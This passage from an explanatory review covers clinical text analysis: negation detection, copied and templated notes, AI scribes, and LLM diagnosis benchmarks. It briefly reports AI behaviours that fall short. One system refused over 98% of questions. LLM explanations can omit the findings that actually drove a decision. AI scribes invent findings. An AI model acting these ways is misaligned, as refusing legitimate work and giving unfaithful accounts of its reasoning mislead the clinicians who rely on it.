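Even when the mother's tuberculosis is correctly labeled as hers, the classifier should still use it, because tuberculosis is infectious and the teacher may have caught it. It should count as an exposure, with a much smaller likelihood ratio than a diagnosis of tuberculosis in the teacher. A family history of heart disease or breast cancer should also have its own, smaller ratio.

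### A detector tuned to one set of notes

Training and testing on the same collection, as Kocaman and colleagues did, can make a detector look better than it is. To measure this effect, Wu and colleagues trained a detector on each of four collections and tested it on the others, alongside a version of NegEx with its rules unchanged. The table gives the F-measure, out of 100, for finding negated items.

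| Detector | SHARPn | i2b2 | MiPACQ | NegEx test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx rules | 62.3 | 82.1 | 71.3 | 95.3 |
| Trained on SHARPn | 93.5 | 80.7 | 61.2 | 87.3 |
| Trained on i2b2 | 74.7 | 93.6 | 71.9 | 95.4 |
| Trained on MiPACQ | 72.9 | 82.6 | 73.6 | 59.3 |
| Trained on the NegEx test set | 58.6 | 81.1 | 70.6 | – |
| Trained on the three other collections | 79.0 | 83.9 | 69.1 | 69.9 |

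NegEx scored 95.3 on sentences from Pittsburgh, where its developers worked, and 62.3 on SHARPn, which consists of radiology notes from the Mayo Clinic and breast cancer notes from Seattle. On SHARPn, i2b2 and MiPACQ, the detector trained on that collection's notes beat the others in the table, though only narrowly on MiPACQ. SHARPn's test set contains only 48 negated items, so the scores on it are rough, but the same pattern appears in i2b2, which has 3,609.

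Part of the cause is that people write differently in different places. "Denies" is a strong clue in most clinical notes, but a radiologist rarely reports what a patient said, and the Seattle notes contain only one example of a patient denying something (smoking). MiPACQ includes encyclopedia articles and questions from doctors. The collections also follow different rules, so a detector can lose points for a correct reading. "Afebrile", meaning without a fever, counts as a negated fever in i2b2 but not in the other three, because it has no separate negating word.

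Wu and colleagues found that neither these differences nor the length and type of the marked phrases fully explained the drop. The amount of data wasn't the main problem either, since a detector trained on a fifth of the i2b2 data did about as well on the other collections as one trained on all of it. Pooling data could even hurt. On the NegEx test set, a detector trained on i2b2 alone scored 95.4, while one trained on all three non-NegEx collections together scored 69.9.

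The best remedy they found was to label some local notes and train on those, as some later projects have done. *Extracting Post-Acute Sequelae of SARS-CoV-2 Infection Symptoms from Clinical Notes* (2025) describes a long COVID symptom detector trained on i2b2 and 30 local notes together. A hospital should first test a negation detector on its own notes, including their abbreviations and list formats, as with the influenza parser that moved from Utah to Pittsburgh.

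According to *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit*, the older rule-based method ConText was still widely used in 2024, and there was no clear evidence that statistical methods were better.

### Do large language models understand "no"?

A large language model (LLM) processes words in order and was trained on text that uses "no evidence of" in many contexts, so it should need fewer local examples. The best recent test, *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It used 6,000 radiology reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan, where software highlights alarming words such as "fracture" and "metastasis" or sends a doctor an alert. If the software ignores negation, up to 40% of the highlighted words can be false alarms.

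The researchers gave three LLMs written rules and ten labelled reports, and asked them to remove every negated passage. They checked whether the models had removed the right alarm words. The F-measure was 0.974 for GPT-5.3 Chat, 0.957 for Gemma 4 and 0.950 for Qwen3.6-Plus. GPT-5.3 Chat missed about 17 of 1,160 negated alarm words. Smaller neural networks trained on 4,200 reports that a radiologist had labelled did slightly better, with their best scores between 0.982 and 0.985.

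All the models handled negations in ordinary sentences well. Negations written in shorthand, such as "(–) Metastasis" or a finding followed by a colon and "No", were harder. Gemma 4 caught 97% of the negations in sentences but only 82% of those in shorthand. GPT-5.3 Chat caught 97% of the shorthand negations.

The smaller networks had the advantage that Wu and colleagues describe, since their training reports came from the same hospitals as the test reports. Labelling those reports would take an expert an estimated 63 to 126 hours. Once trained, the cheapest network to run processed the 1,200 test reports for about one cent, compared with $21.80 for GPT-5.3 Chat. A hospital with millions of reports might reasonably pay for the labels, while one starting a small study would probably do better with an LLM.

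Results elsewhere are mixed. *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing* found that using an LLM only to judge negation led to fewer missed disease complications than using a standard set of rules. In the German emergency study, a general model from Mistral did badly on negation, while a small network trained for the task did consistently well. The study attributes part of the gap to the complex forms negation takes in German.

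Models can still make mistakes on longer, more argumentative text. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* tested the small model GPT-4o-mini on treatment guidelines, and the model correctly answered only 31.6% of the questions whose answer was "no". One guideline stated that dry needling "provides no added benefit" for neck pain when combined with physical therapy, but the model answered that it did help. Guidelines are not clinical notes, and GPT-4o-mini is now an old and weak model. But its errors leaned towards "yes", and a diagnostic system with the same tendency would attribute symptoms to patients who don't have them.

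### Losing the "no" before the model reads it

Even an LLM that can interpret negation correctly may report a denied symptom as present if an earlier step drops the negation. A patient's record may run to hundreds of pages, so many systems first search it and pass only selected passages or facts to the model. If the search step reduces "denies chest pain" to "chest pain", the model cannot detect the error. Common data formats add to the risk. For example, OMOP, a standard layout for health records, leaves negated conditions out of its main table of conditions.

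*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) tested this with 400 questions about 43 patients at a Boston hospital. The tested system turned each patient's notes into a network of facts and gave each fact an assertion status. The table shows the percentage of questions Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly with different kinds of help, according to an automatic scorer.

| What the model received | Negation (110 questions) | Family history (30) | Past illness (50) | All 400 |
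|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 44.5 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 21.8 |
| Selected passages | 76.4 | 43.3 | 46.0 | 50.8 |
| All the notes | 85.5 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 59.2 |
| Passages and facts without status | 66.4 | 43.3 | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Passages and facts with status | 89.1 | 50.0 | 12.0 | 46.2 |
| The same, selected to suit the type of question | 81.8 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 68.5 |

Adding the assertion status raised the score on negation from 66.4% to 89.1%. It also lowered the score on past illness from 42% to 12%, partly because the model interpreted "history of depression" to mean that the depression was over. The labels did not prevent every confusion between patients and their relatives, and one answer attributed a family member's lymphoma to the patient. The method in the last row had the highest overall score, but its software was given the type of each question. When the software identified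 the type from keywords instead, the overall score was 60.2%, about the same as for a model that read all the notes.

These scores are weak evidence, and those for negation are among the weakest. The scorer looked for words such as "no" and "denies". One version of the system refused to answer more than 98% of the questions, yet scored 99.1% on negation because its refusals contained such words. This word matching probably also helps explain how a model with no access to the records reached 44.5%.

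The reference answers also contained the kinds of errors that the test was meant to detect. Software had generated most of them, and Stinard, an emergency physician, reviewed a sample and judged 56% defective. Two outside physicians found faults in 61% to 64%. The software had often interpreted "history of" heart failure to mean that the condition had gone, although clinicians use the phrase for a chronic illness. In eight questions, it had attributed a relative's disease to the patient.

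Stinard also built the system, wrote the test and founded a company that is exploring uses for the technology, all of which the paper discloses. The most independent result comes from two outside physicians, who judged answers to 50 questions without knowing which version had produced them. Both physicians accepted 12 answers from the model alone and 23 from the full system. But the model alone had no access to the records, so the difference mainly shows that having the records helps. A better test of whether assertion labels preserve negation would use more patients, answers written by physicians, and a comparison with the same facts without labels.

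Other developers have built negation into the classifier's input. *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026) describes a system in which an LLM extracts symptoms and a separate program checks each one against a list of negating words in English and Hindi. The classifier then receives one variable for "has the symptom" and another for "denies it". The check works much like NegEx, which is 25 years older.

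*NSIDDx* (Singh, 2026) gives each symptom a value of +1 if the patient has it, −1 if the patient denies it and 0 if nobody recorded it. To score a disease, the program adds up the values of its expected symptoms and divides by the number of those symptoms. Suppose the expected symptoms are fever, cough and chest pain. The teacher has the first two and denies the third, so the score is (1 + 1 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. It would be 0.67 if the note didn't mention chest pain and 1 if the teacher had it.

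This keeps the three cases apart but gives every denial the same weight, whereas naive Bayes can learn that denying a fever is strong evidence against influenza and that denying a rash hardly matters. When Singh's program searches its whole database of diseases, it uses a second score that ignores denied symptoms. Neither score has yet been shown to improve diagnosis. In tests on 750 published case reports, the LLM's five suggestions included a match for the correct disease in about three-quarters of cases, judged by similarity of meaning, while the symptom scores found a match in 4% to 8%. Singh blames the low figures on gaps in the databases' symptom lists.

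## What do templates, copied text and AI-written notes do to a classifier?

A program can interpret "denies chest pain" correctly and still be wrong about the patient, because the words may be a stored phrase and the clinician may never have asked. Clinicians now write only a small part of most hospital notes from scratch. The rest comes from stored phrases, imported results, earlier notes and, increasingly, software that drafts notes from recordings of visits.

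### Where the text comes from

A template may contain a complete normal physical examination, which the clinician inserts with a few keystrokes and then edits. Record software can also import laboratory results and vital signs automatically. A clinician who copies a note forward starts from yesterday's version and updates what has changed.

Some record software logs where each character came from. Wang, Khanna and Najafi used such a log in 2017 to study 23,630 progress notes from the general medicine wards of one US hospital. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the published results, 46% of the text was copied and 18% was typed. An earlier conference abstract, *How Original? Characterizing the Source of Text in Progress Notes*, put the copied share at 50% and the typed share at the same 18%. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste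 and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of log for 60,127 notes from an intensive care unit.

| Notes | Typed or dictated | Copied | Templated or imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine (Wang and colleagues) | 18% | 46% | 36% |
| Intensive care, doctors in training (Grattan and colleagues) | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| Intensive care, supervising doctors (Grattan and colleagues) | 26% | 17% | 57% |

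Copying also seems to be increasing. In the intensive care unit, the copied share of trainees' notes rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%.

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) is the largest count of duplicated text in clinical notes. It covers all 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine, a Philadelphia health system, wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. The study counted a word as duplicated if it was part of a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicated, and 46% of the duplicated text came from a note by someone else. The method misses paraphrases, so the true share may be higher. It also doesn't distinguish a copied paragraph from a template that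 two clinicians both used.

Clinicians have good reasons to use templates and copy text. Templates save time, and Grattan and colleagues found that trainees wrote longer, more templated notes on days when they had more notes to write. Templates also helped US doctors satisfy billing rules that rewarded long lists of checks. Steinkamp and colleagues see copying as a sensible response to software that requires a new document for every visit. A doctor with ten patients would have to read about 85 pages to review their records in full, so the surest way to keep an important fact from being missed is to copy it into the latest note.

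### Findings nobody checked

With a template, a note can include findings that no one looked for. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) measured how often this happens. Observers followed nine emergency doctors in training through 180 visits at two hospitals and recorded the audio. The doctors thought the study was about how they used their time.

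The typical note documented a review of 14 body systems, such as the heart or the skin, but the recordings typically contained questions about only five. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems that doctors had documented as reviewed. In more than half of the notes, the doctor had used a phrase such as "all other systems negative", which the researchers took to cover all 14 systems. When they counted only the systems that doctors had listed individually, the confirmed share was still only 54.2%. The confirmed share for the physical examination was 53.2%.

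These figures may somewhat overstate the problem. The observers followed the trainee, but the supervising doctor also signed the final note, which could include that doctor's own findings. The sample is also small, as three of the original twelve trainees withdrew after learning the study's real purpose.

Most of the unsupported findings concerned parts of the body unrelated to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary symptoms, observers could not confirm 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat, compared with 3 of 55 documented examinations of the abdomen or genitals. A classifier could therefore reasonably give more weight to a negative finding that is related to the complaint than to one that isn't.

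Automatic denials also make real ones less informative. In the earlier example, 60% of influenza notes and 40% of other notes contained a denial of chest pain, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Suppose a new template adds the denial to every note that would otherwise not mention chest pain. If 90% of influenza notes and 80% of others then contain it, the ratio falls to about 1.1. A classifier trained on these notes would give the feverish teacher a 60% probability of influenza instead of 67%, even if the doctor had asked about chest pain. A classifier trained before the template arrived would make the opposite mistake by applying the old ratio of 1.5 to automatic denials.

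### Problems that are already over

Copied text can go out of date. Grattan and colleagues compared the copied text in 173 trainees' notes with orders, laboratory results and scan reports from the preceding 24 hours. They found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. According to one note, a patient had improved and was stopping dobutamine, a heart drug, but the patient had since got worse and restarted it. Another note contained the phrase "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had just had two scans.

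Most of the 521 errors were omissions, such as a drug missing from the plan, and these were no more common in notes with more copying. Only 58 were outdated statements, about one for every three notes. These were more common in notes with more copying, though the correlation was weak (0.22). One person did all the checking, so another reviewer might have counted differently.

A classifier counts an outdated statement the same way as a current one. If the teacher's fever ends on Tuesday but the doctor keeps copying "fever" into the notes until Friday, the classifier will still count it on Friday. A suspected diagnosis that the doctors have since ruled out can stay in the notes the same way. Correcting the original note doesn't help, because the copies remain.

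*From Sentiment to Signal*, a 2026 paper on AI in intensive care, recommends that programs give heavily duplicated notes less weight or decline to make a prediction from them. Developers would then have to report how often the program declined, since a program that declines on most notes is of little use.

### The same evidence counted again

Repetition can distort a diagnosis even when every copy is accurate. Multinomial naive Bayes counts each repeated mention of a symptom as new evidence. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one mention each of "fever" and "cough" multiplies the odds of influenza by 12, giving odds of 12 to 9. If the doctor copies the sentence containing both words once, the program multiplies the odds by 12 again.

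| Times the note mentions fever and cough | Odds of influenza | Probability, counting every occurrence | Probability, counting presence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 to 9 | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 144 to 9 | 94% | 57% |
| 3 | 1,728 to 9 | 99.5% | 57% |

The patient is the same in every row. Copying can also change the ranking of patients. If "aches" has a ratio of 5, a patient whose note mentions fever, cough and aches once each has a probability of 87%. The program would rank that patient below one who has only fever and cough but whose doctor copied the sentence. Long hospital stays produce the most copying, so the program would partly measure how long a patient had been in hospital.

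The Bernoulli version and binary naive Bayes avoid this problem, because a second "fever" in the same note changes nothing for them.

However, this protection only works within a single document. Suppose a training set contains ten influenza patients. Nine have one note each, and the tenth stays for three weeks and has 21 notes that all contain the word "village". The word then appears in 21 of the 30 influenza notes, so the Bernoulli version estimates its probability at about 70%, although only one patient in ten lives in a village. Counting patients instead of notes would correct the estimate.

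Copied text can also make test results misleading. If some of a patient's notes are in the training set and near-identical ones are in the test set, the classifier can score well by recognising the patient. Developers should therefore keep all of a patient's notes in the same set.

### How a template becomes a false clue

A template can mislead a classifier even if it contains no wrong findings. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have influenza. Its walk-in clinic sees 200 of them, including 60 of those with influenza, and its template ends every note with "hand hygiene performed". If no other clinic uses the phrase, it appears in the notes of 60% of patients with influenza and 16% of those without, or about 3.9 times as often. A classifier trained on these notes can learn to treat the phrase as a sign of influenza, although it only shows which clinic the patient visited.

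The clue is partly legitimate, since 30% of the walk-in patients have influenza. But naive Bayes counts "hand", "hygiene" and "performed" as three separate pieces of evidence. Together they multiply the odds by 57, which raises the probability from 10% to 86% before the program uses any symptoms.

If the hospital later introduces the template everywhere, every patient will get the same boost, and the teacher's probability will rise from 57% to 99%. If a fracture clinic at another hospital used the phrase, the classifier would mistakenly diagnose influenza in the clinic's patients. Logistic regression would avoid most of the triple counting but would still learn the link between the phrase and the disease.

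Changes in templates may already have affected a real system. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a program that searches patients' notes for harmful immune reactions. It performed worse in live use than on the older notes its developers had used to build it. The developers attribute the drop to a combination of causes, including new templates and a wider range of patients, so the share due to templates is unknown.

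### Removing the repeats

*Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* (Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad, 2013) tested whether repeated text harms programs that learn from notes, and whether deleting it helps. The study used 8,557 notes on 1,247 patients in New York with chronic kidney disease. On average, 29% of the words in one note matched a passage in another note on the same patient. Between notes on different patients, the figure was only 2.9%, even though they all had the same disease, so most of the repetition probably came from copying.

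The researchers first used a program to find pairs of words that occur together unusually often, such as "heart" and "attack". Such pairs can reveal medical terms that are missing from dictionaries. In the full set of notes, more than a third of the pairs each appeared in the notes of three patients or fewer. One was "Doe NP", from a nurse practitioner's signature in a note that someone had copied five times.

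The researchers then tried two remedies. One kept only each patient's latest note. The other, called fingerprinting, compared short stretches of text and left out notes that overlapped too much with others.

| Notes used | Number of notes | Word pairs found | Pairs from three patients or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8,557 | 15,814 | 36% |
| Latest note for each patient | 1,247 | 2,527 | 1% |
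| Near-duplicates removed | 3,970 | 6,034 | 6% |

They also trained a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, and measured how well it fitted notes left out of its training. The model trained on all 8,557 notes did no better than the one trained on the latest 1,247. The model trained on the 3,970 notes left after fingerprinting fitted better than either, so adding notes helped only when they contained new text.

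These experiments didn't involve diagnosis. Liu, Capurro and colleagues (2022) came closer in *“Note Bloat” Impacts Deep Learning-Based NLP Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks*, which tested neural networks on four clinical prediction tasks. Removing duplicates usually did little harm and sometimes improved the results significantly. The researchers could also turn correct predictions into wrong ones just by adding duplicate notes to a patient's record.

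Cahoon and colleagues tested removal on a much larger scale with a program called TRACE. It uses the record software's log to identify which templates and earlier notes went into each note, then searches for matching stretches of at least 50 characters. It deletes the templated text and keeps only the first copy of anything repeated. Without a log, it searches for recurring sentences and paragraphs. In the full records of 1,000 Stanford patients, TRACE removed 47.3% of the text. Two physicians judged that between 0.3% and 6.6% of the text it had marked as templated was the note author's own writing, though they couldn't determine the origin of another 7% to 16%.

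Removing this text barely changed accuracy. The AUC for predicting readmission within 30 days went from 0.802 to 0.803 at Stanford and from 0.712 to 0.708 in Boston. An LLM extracted facts such as other illnesses about equally well from either version of the notes. However, at the chosen cut-offs, the readmission models became more sensitive and less specific, while a model for heavy bleeding after childbirth changed in the opposite direction. A hospital that starts cleaning its notes should therefore recheck its cut-offs.

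The main benefit so far is lower cost. Cahoon and colleagues estimate that if Stanford ran one LLM query per visit over each patient's full record, TRACE would save between $1 million and $13.6 million over three years, depending on the model. They also expect that removing templates will help classifiers work at other hospitals, but they haven't tested this.

Removing repeated text can delete too much. Fingerprinting discards whole notes, including any new sentences in them. *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks* (2023) reports that its strictest setting cut the median note in one collection from 139 words to 10. TRACE's search for recurring text treats a passage as templated if it occurs in the records of more than five patients, so it may delete the description of a normal examination that the doctor did carry out.

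Repetition can also be informative. *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (2021) points out that it may mean a condition is continuing. If a program keeps only the first mention of a fever, it can't distinguish a patient who was feverish for one day from one who was feverish for a week. It may be better to keep the copied text but mark it as copied, so that a classifier can learn how much weight to give it. *Redundancy-Aware Topic Modeling for Patient Record Notes* describes a topic model designed to account for repetition.

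### Notes drafted from a recording

AI scribes draft the whole note. In NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026), the family physician Mara Gordon describes hers. After the patient agrees, a phone app records the visit. Speech recognition software transcribes the recording and separates the speakers, and an LLM rewrites the transcript as a note for the doctor to correct. Gordon likes being able to look at the patient instead of the screen.

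Scribes also save some time. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cites a study of 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. Adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled work.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 31 California physicians to check AI-written drafts of notes from their own visits, usually within hours (*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). Of 356 drafts from the summer of 2024, 18% left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained invented information and 9.3% wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation. Errors that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected appeared in 5.3%.

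Some of these errors would mislead a diagnostic classifier. One draft wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes, and another listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. A third left out weight loss and fatigue, which many classifiers would then treat as absent. Gordon reports that scribes sometimes confuse "I do" with "I do not". A program that detects negation can't correct this, because the note clearly states the wrong answer.

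Errors in a draft stay in the record unless the physician corrects them. In the 960 drafts for which Taylor and colleagues had editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the drafts untouched, though some of those may have needed no changes.

HealthDay's *ACP lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026) describes a study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes on the same five standardised cases. The AI notes scored lower, especially for thoroughness, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites AI notes that included physical findings from examinations that never took place, much as templates do. It also cites research in which speech recognition made twice as many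 errors for Black speakers, so a classifier could receive poorer notes about some patients than others.

### New wording and new lengths

Even an accurate AI draft may use different words from the notes that trained the classifier. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 sections of AI drafts with the final versions. The drafts often used everyday language, which clinicians tended to replace with clinical terms. A classifier trained on notes that use "hypertension" might handle "high blood pressure" poorly, so its result could depend on how carefully the doctor edits the draft.

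AI scribes have no consistent effect on note length. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, cites one study in which AI scribes were associated with shorter emergency notes. In another, physicians contributed more text themselves with an AI scribe than with a human one. Shorter notes could mean less padding or more omissions.

AI scribes may also change how often notes that record symptoms come with a diagnosis. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) compared notes from 20,302 annual check-ups, written with an AI scribe (5,076 check-ups), a human scribe or no scribe. The AI-drafted notes recorded more psychiatric symptoms on average, but doctors using AI scribes were less likely to diagnose or treat depression, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to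 Less Diagnosis, Treatment*. The study can't show that the scribes caused this. If the pattern is general, though, a classifier trained on older notes would flag more patients for depression than their doctors diagnosed, because words such as "tired" and "low mood" would appear in more notes without a diagnosis of depression.

### When one AI reads another's notes

No published test appears to compare a diagnostic classifier's accuracy on AI-drafted and clinician-written notes of the same visits. In the closest study, *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) took 300 hospital patients' records from before AI scribes existed, added AI-written text, and had LLMs summarise each stay.

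In one experiment, researchers inserted AI summaries of the earlier notes until these made up as much as half of the record. For comparison, they inserted the same amount of copied or templated text. The copied and templated text made little difference to the final summaries an LLM wrote from the record, but the AI summaries made them worse. Another LLM rated the final summaries' accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with copied passages. This effect was modest, about half the normal variation between two attempts at the same summary. Having an LLM reword copied notes without changing their content had no such effect, so the harm came from the content of the AI summaries rather than their style.

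In the other experiment, the researchers added a diagnosis that the record did not support, worded as a possibility. The main model repeated it in 24.6% of summaries when the diagnosis commonly accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it doesn't. When a different LLM wrote the additions, which were also shorter, the rates fell to 10.2% and 8.3%. The summaries almost never presented the diagnosis as confirmed. A clinician reviewed 24 cases and judged only 14 of the added diagnoses unsupported. The model had repeated seven of these, and the clinician thought five could lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

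A bag-of-words classifier might do worse, since it would count "possible pneumonia" almost the same as "pneumonia". The five standardised cases that HealthDay describes suggest a way to test this. Researchers could have people and AI scribes write notes on the same recorded visits, run one classifier on both sets, and compare its predictions with a diagnosis made without either note.

Training new models on AI-written notes could cause further damage. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) repeatedly retrained language models on clinical text that earlier models had generated. In an experiment that started with 790 real notes, the number of different words fell by 69%, from 18,970 to 5,850. In a separate experiment with eye clinic notes, the terms needed to tell types of glaucoma apart became 78.5% less common. These experiments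 are close to a worst case, because clinicians still write or correct much of the text in real hospital records. But recognizing rare diseases depends on rare words, which a classifier can't learn if they have disappeared from its training notes.

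## How well do large language models diagnose from notes?

A doctor could give the feverish teacher's note to an LLM and ask for a diagnosis without first training a model. The LLM would probably suggest influenza, and it might add tuberculosis because of the mother's illness. A naive Bayes classifier could suggest tuberculosis only if its training data included notes from tuberculosis patients.

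### What changes when an LLM reads the note

An LLM splits a note into words and parts of words and represents each one as a list of numbers. It then repeatedly adjusts each list according to the surrounding text, so "chest pain" gets a different representation after "denies" than after "reports". This usually lets it recognise a denial, which a bag-of-words model can't. LLMs also need few or no labelled cases, because their training text already links symptoms to diseases.

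An LLM can also explain its answer in ordinary language, but the explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, warn that an explanation can omit the findings that led to a decision. A more direct check is to delete a finding and run the case again. Bao and colleagues did this with their own system, which returns probabilities instead of text. When they removed two pancreatic enzyme results from 37 cases of pancreatitis, accuracy fell by 54 percentage points. Removing any other source of information from these cases made no difference.

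An LLM's stated confidence also means something different from a naive Bayes probability. Naive Bayes calculated the teacher's 57% from counts of the clinic's patients and the words in their notes. An LLM that answers "80% sure" has generated that number as text, without counting anyone at the clinic. It might give the same figure in an epidemic and in summer, even though the teacher's risk would be very different.

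Developers can get a more useful measure by reading the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, or by running the case several times and checking how often the answers agree. Both measures can separate safer answers from riskier ones, but a hospital would still have to check them against its own patients' diagnoses before treating either as a probability of disease.

### Prompting a general model or training one on local notes

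The simplest way to use an LLM is to prompt a general model, giving it the note, instructions and perhaps a few worked examples. Developers can also turn the model into an agent, a program that requests examinations and test results one at a time before it gives a diagnosis.

The alternative is fine-tuning, in which a hospital continues the model's training on its own labelled notes. The model learns local abbreviations and headings but also local coding errors, and it may memorise details about patients.

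With fine-tuning, a small model can diagnose better than a large one given only instructions. In *Reliability-Oriented Multilingual Orthopedic Diagnosis*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories, including one for notes with too little evidence. Small fine-tuned networks separated the categories better than general LLMs did, and their confidence was more reliable. Only the small networks were trained on labelled examples, and Ali and colleagues point out that the result doesn't apply to fine-tuned LLMs.

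Extra training on general medical text seems to help less. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, tested 14 models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients in breast cancer screening or treatment. Neither the medical models nor the Finnish-language ones were consistently better than general models. The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 95.3% correctly. Because the questions asked for facts in the record, such as whether the patient had received drug treatment before surgery, the results show that LLMs can find information in long notes but not that they can diagnose.

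### Results on real patients

LLMs did well on medical exams before they did well on hospital records. In 2024, Hager and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2 on 2,400 real hospital cases covering four conditions, and the models did worse than physicians.

Newer models have done much better on this kind of test. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), by Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, including Hager, describes a larger version with 10,000 cases and 19 conditions. The model starts with the patient's history and requests particular examinations, blood tests or scans. Software returns the real findings or reports that they are unavailable. The larger models, which included Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3.6, diagnosed 82% to 88% of the patients correctly and the very small Qwen3.5 2B diagnosed 51%, but no physicians took the test for comparison.

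*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced physicians on 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and the physicians each listed possible diagnoses from the written record at three points in the visit. Two other physicians rated the lists without knowing whether the model or a physician had written them. The table shows how often a list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

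| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the better physician was largest at triage, at nine patients, and had almost disappeared by admission. The raters gave the same score only 54% of the time, so small differences in the table mean little. They could rarely tell the model's lists from the physicians', so bias towards either side is unlikely.

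The comparison probably favoured the model, because the model and the physicians both worked from text alone, while physicians normally also see and hear the patient. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, pointed out that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. OpenAI has since replaced o1 with newer models.

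An agent called MIRA has also outperformed physicians in simulation. It questions a simulated patient, whose answers come from a real patient's notes, and orders tests in a copy of a hospital record system. Nature Asia reports that its average accuracy was 87.8% on more than 500 emergency cases, compared with 78.1% for a panel of physicians. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes the tests as retrospective simulations, so MIRA's answers did not affect any patient's care.

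Bao and colleagues then compared a later version of MIRA, running on three LLMs, with their own system, Decision2Care. At each step, Decision2Care gives a probability for every available option and uses fixed rules to turn those probabilities into actions. They tested the systems on 546 emergency admissions of patients with one of 12 diseases, using the diagnosis recorded for each admission as the reference standard.

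| System | Accuracy | Typical time per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | 86.5% | 2.2 seconds | $0.002 |
| MIRA with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 93 seconds | $0.04 |
| MIRA with GLM-5 | 89.9% | 92 seconds | $0.13 |
| MIRA with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 100 seconds | $0.15 |

In the original MIRA study, four physicians correctly diagnosed 77.6% of 290 patients from the same collection. With the results adjusted to the same mix of diseases, Decision2Care scored 84.6%.

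These averages depend heavily on which diseases the patients had. Just over half of the 546 patients had appendicitis or an inflamed gallbladder. All four systems were right in at least 98% of appendicitis cases, but in only 37% to 53% of the 21 pneumonia cases. The same systems would be less accurate at a hospital with more pneumonia and less appendicitis.

### How much of the diagnosis was already in the record

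Bao and colleagues excluded admissions whose history revealed the diagnosis, but the systems could still read radiology reports. Decision2Care chose the correct diagnosis 59.3% of the time with the history alone, and 86.5% of the time when it also had the test results. Among the 303 patients who had CT reports, removing those reports lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points. Radiologists often name the disease in a report, so part of the system's success may come from repeating a specialist's conclusion.

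The history can also contain hindsight. Schwethelm and colleagues took their histories from discharge summaries, which they acknowledge may leave out distracting observations and diagnoses that the doctors considered and rejected. The benchmark *EarlyDx* (2026) reduces this problem by using only what was in the record when doctors decided to admit the patient. It also checks that the evidence available at that time supports each diagnosis in the reference standard.

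The recorded diagnosis isn't always a fair test either. One patient in Bao and colleagues' study had a CT scan the day after surgery to remove an inflamed gallbladder. Decision2Care diagnosed the bleeding that the scan showed, but this counted as an error because the recorded diagnosis was gallbladder inflammation.

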